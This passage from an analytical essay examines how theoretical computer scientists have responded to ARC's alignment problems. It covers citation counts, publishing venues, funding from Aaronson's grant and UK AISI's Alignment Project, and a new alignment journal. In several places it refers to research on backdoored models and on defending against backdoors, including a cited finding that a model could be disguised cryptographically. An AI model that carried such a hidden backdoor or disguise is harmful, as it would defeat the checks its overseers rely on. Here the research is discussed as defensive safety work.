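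These terms suited anyone who solved a problem outright, because they could publish first and did not need ARC's permission. They were less favourable to people with partial results, who were told only that they might receive a smaller prize. All three awards were for partial results, and once ARC had dropped the requirement behind the problems, it had little reason to write the paper that a contributor might have joined as a co-author. Angell published independently after the contest had closed and named ARC in the paper's title, which gives prominent credit to ARC but not to Christiano, who had posted the problems.

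### ARC's outputs and their citations

The table lists the main outputs in which ARC posed or worked on these problems, with the number of papers by outsiders known to cite each one. The counts come from reference lists and from text searches in 2026, including a search of arXiv on 4 December for the backdoor paper. They are minimums because no citation index was available. A dash marks an output that the searches did not cover.

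| Date | Output | Format | Outside papers citing it | Of those, with TCS authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Paper on heuristic estimators | arXiv | – | – |
| May 2023 | Matrix completion problems | Blog only | 1 | 0 |
| September 2024 | Backdoor paper | Refereed (ITCS 2025) | 4 | 3 |
| October 2024 | Paper on iterated estimation | arXiv | – | – |
| February 2025 | No-coincidence conjecture | Blog only | 1 | 1 |
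| 2025 | Matching sampling principle | Blog only | – | – |
| May 2026 | Paper on wide random networks | arXiv | – | – |
| 2026 | White-Box Estimation Challenge | Blog and contest site | – | – |

The arXiv search found three of the four papers known to cite the backdoor paper. It missed one by Dunbar and Aaronson, which cites the backdoor paper with its ITCS volume and page numbers. The search could easily have missed others.

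ARC's refereed paper has four citations and the conjecture has one, but that difference is a weak argument for refereed publication. Two of the four citing papers came out at almost the same time as ARC's and cite it only for comparison. Of the two later papers, Kaneko's restates two of ARC's theorems, and Dunbar and Aaronson's mentions the paper in half a sentence, as evidence that someone could disguise a model cryptographically. The one paper that cites the conjecture is entirely about how to state it for neural networks.

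The backdoor paper also had an existing audience of cryptographers who would want to compare definitions, because Goldwasser and others had made backdoors a topic in cryptography in 2022. ARC believed that nobody had previously weakened NP = coNP in the way its conjecture does, so the conjecture had no such audience.

Some outputs are too recent to judge. By December 2026, the conjecture had been public for 22 months and the paper on wide random networks for about seven. A theorist who began work on the conjecture in its first year might still have nothing to publish.

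The conjecture's difficulty also makes it less useful to cite. Theorists often cite an unproved statement because they can derive something from it, as cryptographers do with hardness assumptions. De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* derives a stronger version of the conjecture under an extra assumption, but nobody is known to have used the conjecture to prove anything about another problem.

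Disbelief may discourage work as well, since the many theorists who reportedly think the conjecture is false have little hope of disproving it outright.

Finally, the sample is tiny. The six citations in the table come from five papers, and one more paper about the conjecture would double its count. The figures can't show which of the three possible explanations considered here accounts for ARC's limited uptake: that ARC published informally, that its interest in alignment put theorists off, or that this kind of work has no standard venue.

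### Publishing on a blog

A theorist who followed ECCC and the main conferences could easily have missed the conjecture. ARC put it on its own website and directed comments to LessWrong, where most people who replied were already interested in alignment. A short preprint on ECCC would have reached the specialists most likely to have an opinion.

*An Alignment Journal*, a post by the organisers of a new journal for alignment research, complains more broadly that online distribution is very fast but feedback is "extremely uneven", and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. Universities regard such reviewing as informal, so experts generally get no reward for it. The comments on ARC's conjecture fit this description, since no reader pointed out the mistake in its footnote.

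Still, ARC's other problems suggest that the format was not decisive. Christiano and colleagues posted their 2022 paper on arXiv and stated its main open problem in the abstract, but two years later ARC's review of related work listed no outside attempt to build a heuristic estimator. The matrix problems appeared only on a blog and MathOverflow, yet they drew useful replies from Hazan at Princeton and Ben-David at Waterloo within months. They had precise statements and a cash prize, whereas the 2022 problem had no prize and no complete formal statement.

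Theorists are also willing to cite web pages. Dunbar and Aaronson's reference list has 19 entries. Twelve give an arXiv address, and three point to work published only on the web, namely Neyman's post and two reports by researchers at Anthropic. A preprint of the conjecture would have looked much like most entries on the list, and it would have taken ARC little extra work, since Neyman's post already contained the statement, the motivation and a reduction.

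The conjecture probably reached Austin through personal contacts. Aaronson calls Neyman a "friend and collaborator". He and Dunbar also thank Vaintrob, who had spent three months at ARC, for pointing them to the relevant parts of the textbook behind their theorem. People with such contacts can hear about a problem without a preprint, but other theorists might need one. The lack of a preprint could therefore help explain why the only known academic paper came from a group with close ties to ARC.

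Aaronson's blog then brought the conjecture to many theorists who do not read LessWrong. Of the first eleven comments below his talk, three were about deadlines for PhD applications, one discussed the digest question, and none was about the conjecture. Blog comments are a poor measure of research interest, but these suggest that telling theorists about the conjecture was not enough to get them working on it.

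No theorist is known to have given the blog format as a reason for ignoring an ARC problem. The effect on credit is easier to see. Dunbar and Aaronson did everything they could to credit the conjecture, but Neyman may still have no countable citation from it. Publishing on a blog therefore probably reduced the formal credit ARC's authors received more than it reduced attention to the problems.

### What the alignment motive brought

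Aaronson came to these problems through OpenAI, which recruited him to its alignment team in 2022 after he had spent most of about 25 years studying quantum computers. The team wanted to know whether famous theorems about interactive proofs could help a weak but trustworthy judge get the truth out of a powerful AI system. After two years on leave at OpenAI, he got a grant to build a group at the University of Texas at Austin that looks for ways to apply theoretical computer science to alignment.

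Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists the grant as $1,650,000 over three years. That is 1,100 times what ARC paid for the matrix problems, although the grant has to support a whole group working on several topics. It supported Dunbar and Aaronson's paper, so the most substantial academic work on the conjecture would probably not exist without the alignment motive.

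In late 2025 the group was recruiting PhD students, as well as postdoctoral fellows for two-year terms starting in autumn 2026. Aaronson's notice offered people who sent in their own problems the chance to present them to the group, but it listed none of ARC's. In the talk that followed, from UK AISI's October 2025 workshop, he described two of ARC's problems and said that understanding a network from its weights might be the clearest place for theoretical computer science to contribute to alignment. He was endorsing the subject ARC works on, although he doubts ARC's conjecture.

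The same blog post included an advertisement, sent to Aaronson by Neyman, for ARC's ten-week visiting positions. The advertisement listed theoretical computer science among the suitable fields and mentioned ARC's work on estimating averages without sampling, but not the no-coincidence conjecture.

Positions at ARC make academic uptake of its problems harder to measure. A theorist who takes one no longer counts as an outsider, so if ARC recruits the most interested theorists, a count of outside papers will understate interest in the problems.

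### Whether the motive puts theorists off

A theorist who doesn't share ARC's concern about AI has to take it on trust that an answer would matter. The value of an answer can also change quickly, as it did when ARC stopped needing the matrix problems solved.

Even a sympathetic theorist can find it difficult to turn concerns about AI into mathematics. Aaronson gives the example of debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. The theorems that OpenAI hoped to use all assume that the disputed claim has been stated formally, and he asked how anybody could formalise "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He suspected that formalising such claims was about 90 per cent of the problem. ARC had already done much of that work for the conjecture, so this objection applies to it less than to most alignment questions.

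Some theorists have also taken up other problems connected with AI safety, so they evidently don't object to a problem because it comes from AI. While at OpenAI, Aaronson proposed watermarking the output of language models by hiding a statistical signal in the random choices a model makes. He names several theorists who have since worked on watermarks, including Miranda Christ at Columbia and Or Zamir at Tel Aviv University. Zamir also co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors.

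But watermarks have everyday uses. Many of Aaronson's colleagues want to know whether their students are using AI to write essays, while some alignment researchers have told him that they care about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not about term papers. A theorist can work on watermarks without any interest in ARC's concerns. Watermarking is therefore an imperfect comparison, since it shows that theorists like problems about AI but doesn't show whether this extends to superintelligence.

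ARC seems to have anticipated the difficulty. Its post on the conjecture gives theorists reasons to be interested before explaining why ARC cares, and the backdoor paper discusses alignment only after the theorems. Dunbar and Aaronson go further by writing about interpretability and reliability and mentioning alignment only in ARC's name and the title of their grant.

Two theorists have publicly supported alignment research as expert advisers to the Alignment Project, a fund run by UK AISI. Andrea Lincoln, who co-wrote the 2024 iterated estimation paper with ARC, calls the alignment problem "fundamental". Shafi Goldwasser, whose group compared its backdoor defence with ARC's, stresses that AI is an attractive target for attackers, a more traditional concern for a cryptographer. Both say they believe solutions are necessary and praise "approaches that seek to get provable guarantees of alignment".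 The two statements are worded so similarly that they may have started from a common draft.

Neither statement is about ARC's problems, and advisers to an alignment fund are not typical of their field. The most useful views would come from theorists who read the conjecture and decided against working on it, but none is known to have explained why. Neyman doesn't report that any of the professors he consulted objected to the conjecture's motive. The money and attention that alignment brought are well documented, but the idea that alignment drove theorists away is still a guess.

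### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and the total later rose to £27 million. Unlike Aaronson's recruitment notice, the fund's agenda for complexity theory names ARC's problems explicitly. It contains 34 numbered problems, and three of them come from ARC's work:

- prove the no-coincidence conjecture;
- find methods for estimating the probability of rare events, with or without sampling;
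- find a natural class of functions that someone can defend efficiently against backdoors but cannot learn efficiently.

For the second problem, UK AISI says it would welcome even a "galactic" algorithm, one too slow for inputs of any realistic size. That makes the problem more attractive to theorists, who often care about how an algorithm's running time grows rather than whether anyone could run it. The third problem repeats the backdoor paper's central challenge. The agenda does not list the matrix problems or the digest question. Its largest group, ten of the 34 problems, is about debate.

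The first problem is to prove the conjecture, which ARC doubts anyone can do. ARC considers it more realistic to find a verifier that very likely works, but the agenda includes neither that goal nor a refutation under a cryptographic assumption, which might suit the many theorists who doubt the conjecture.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8 per cent of applications. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the first awards to 20 February 2026. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the 60 projects shared £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

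UK AISI described three of the funded projects in detail. One aims to build an AI system that is safe by design, another applies the economics of incentives to AI, and the third tries to make training more predictable. None concerns an ARC problem, but the three were chosen to show the fund's range and are weak evidence about the other 57 projects. The assessors' criteria included feasibility, so it would have been hard to win a grant with a plan to prove the no-coincidence conjecture. A proposal on the backdoor question would have had a better chance, because the question is clearly stated and work on it might yield partial results.

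In February 2026 UK AISI said the fund's next round would open that summer. By August the fund's web page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. A theorist who learned of ARC's problems from the agenda in the spring would have had no second round to apply to. By December the projects funded in February had been running for at most nine or ten months, so it would be unfair to judge the fund by whether they had produced papers on ARC's problems.

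### A place to publish

Theorists already have good venues for theorems about the subjects ARC studies. ITCS accepted the backdoor paper, STOC accepted the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, and cryptographers have published on random reversible circuits at CRYPTO. Work without a main theorem is harder to publish. ARC's post on the conjecture contains a definition, an account of failed versions and a short reduction. A conference committee would probably have wanted a result as well.

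Outsiders who work on the conjecture face the same difficulty. Suppose a graduate student spent a year testing possible verifiers and found a circuit that defeated each one. The student would have learned something useful to ARC but might have no paper to show a hiring committee. A workshop presentation would not help much because, as the organisers of the new alignment journal point out, workshops can support good research but don't provide the formal publications that careers depend on.

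The organisers introduced their project in an earlier post, also called *An Alignment Journal*, as a source of rapid peer review for foundational research that existing venues serve badly. They planned to pay reviewers, credit them for their reviews and have them write a summary of each paper. This could address the organisers' complaint that experts get no reward for reading informal work. The organisers have an interest in arguing that a gap exists, but their description fits the conjecture well.

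In 2026 the Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It welcomes theorems, impossibility results, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". It particularly wants more negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can explain. ARC has several negative results, including Neyman's result about P and PP, which ARC stated without a proof. A careful analysis of why each abandoned version of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture failed might also make a paper.

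The journal does not publish a list of open problems. Its suggested topics include learning theory, probability and decision theory but not complexity theory, though the editors call their list of topics "suggestive rather than exhaustive". They require every paper to be on one of five preprint servers, including ECCC. To submit its conjecture, ARC would therefore have to post a citable preprint, which it did not do in 2025. Christiano sits on the journal's advisory board, whose members give strategic advice but do not normally handle papers.

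A young complexity theorist would have good reasons to send a strong result somewhere other than the journal. The journal is archival, so authors can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference, and hiring committees in theoretical computer science already know how to value a STOC paper. But the journal will consider a substantially expanded version of a conference paper. Theorists would therefore do best to use it for expanded versions of results they had already presented at ITCS or STOC, or for work that those conferences would not take.

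The editors also ask that a paper be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. A partial result on the backdoor question might interest complexity theorists and still fail this test. A result on the conjecture itself might fail too, since ARC had moved on to estimating averages by the time the journal opened.

The backdoor paper appeared at a respected theory conference and stated its open questions precisely. UK AISI repeated one of them in its agenda. By 4 December 2026, none of the four outside papers known to cite the backdoor paper had made progress on any of these questions. The lack of a venue does not explain this, because a theorist could have published an answer at the same conference.
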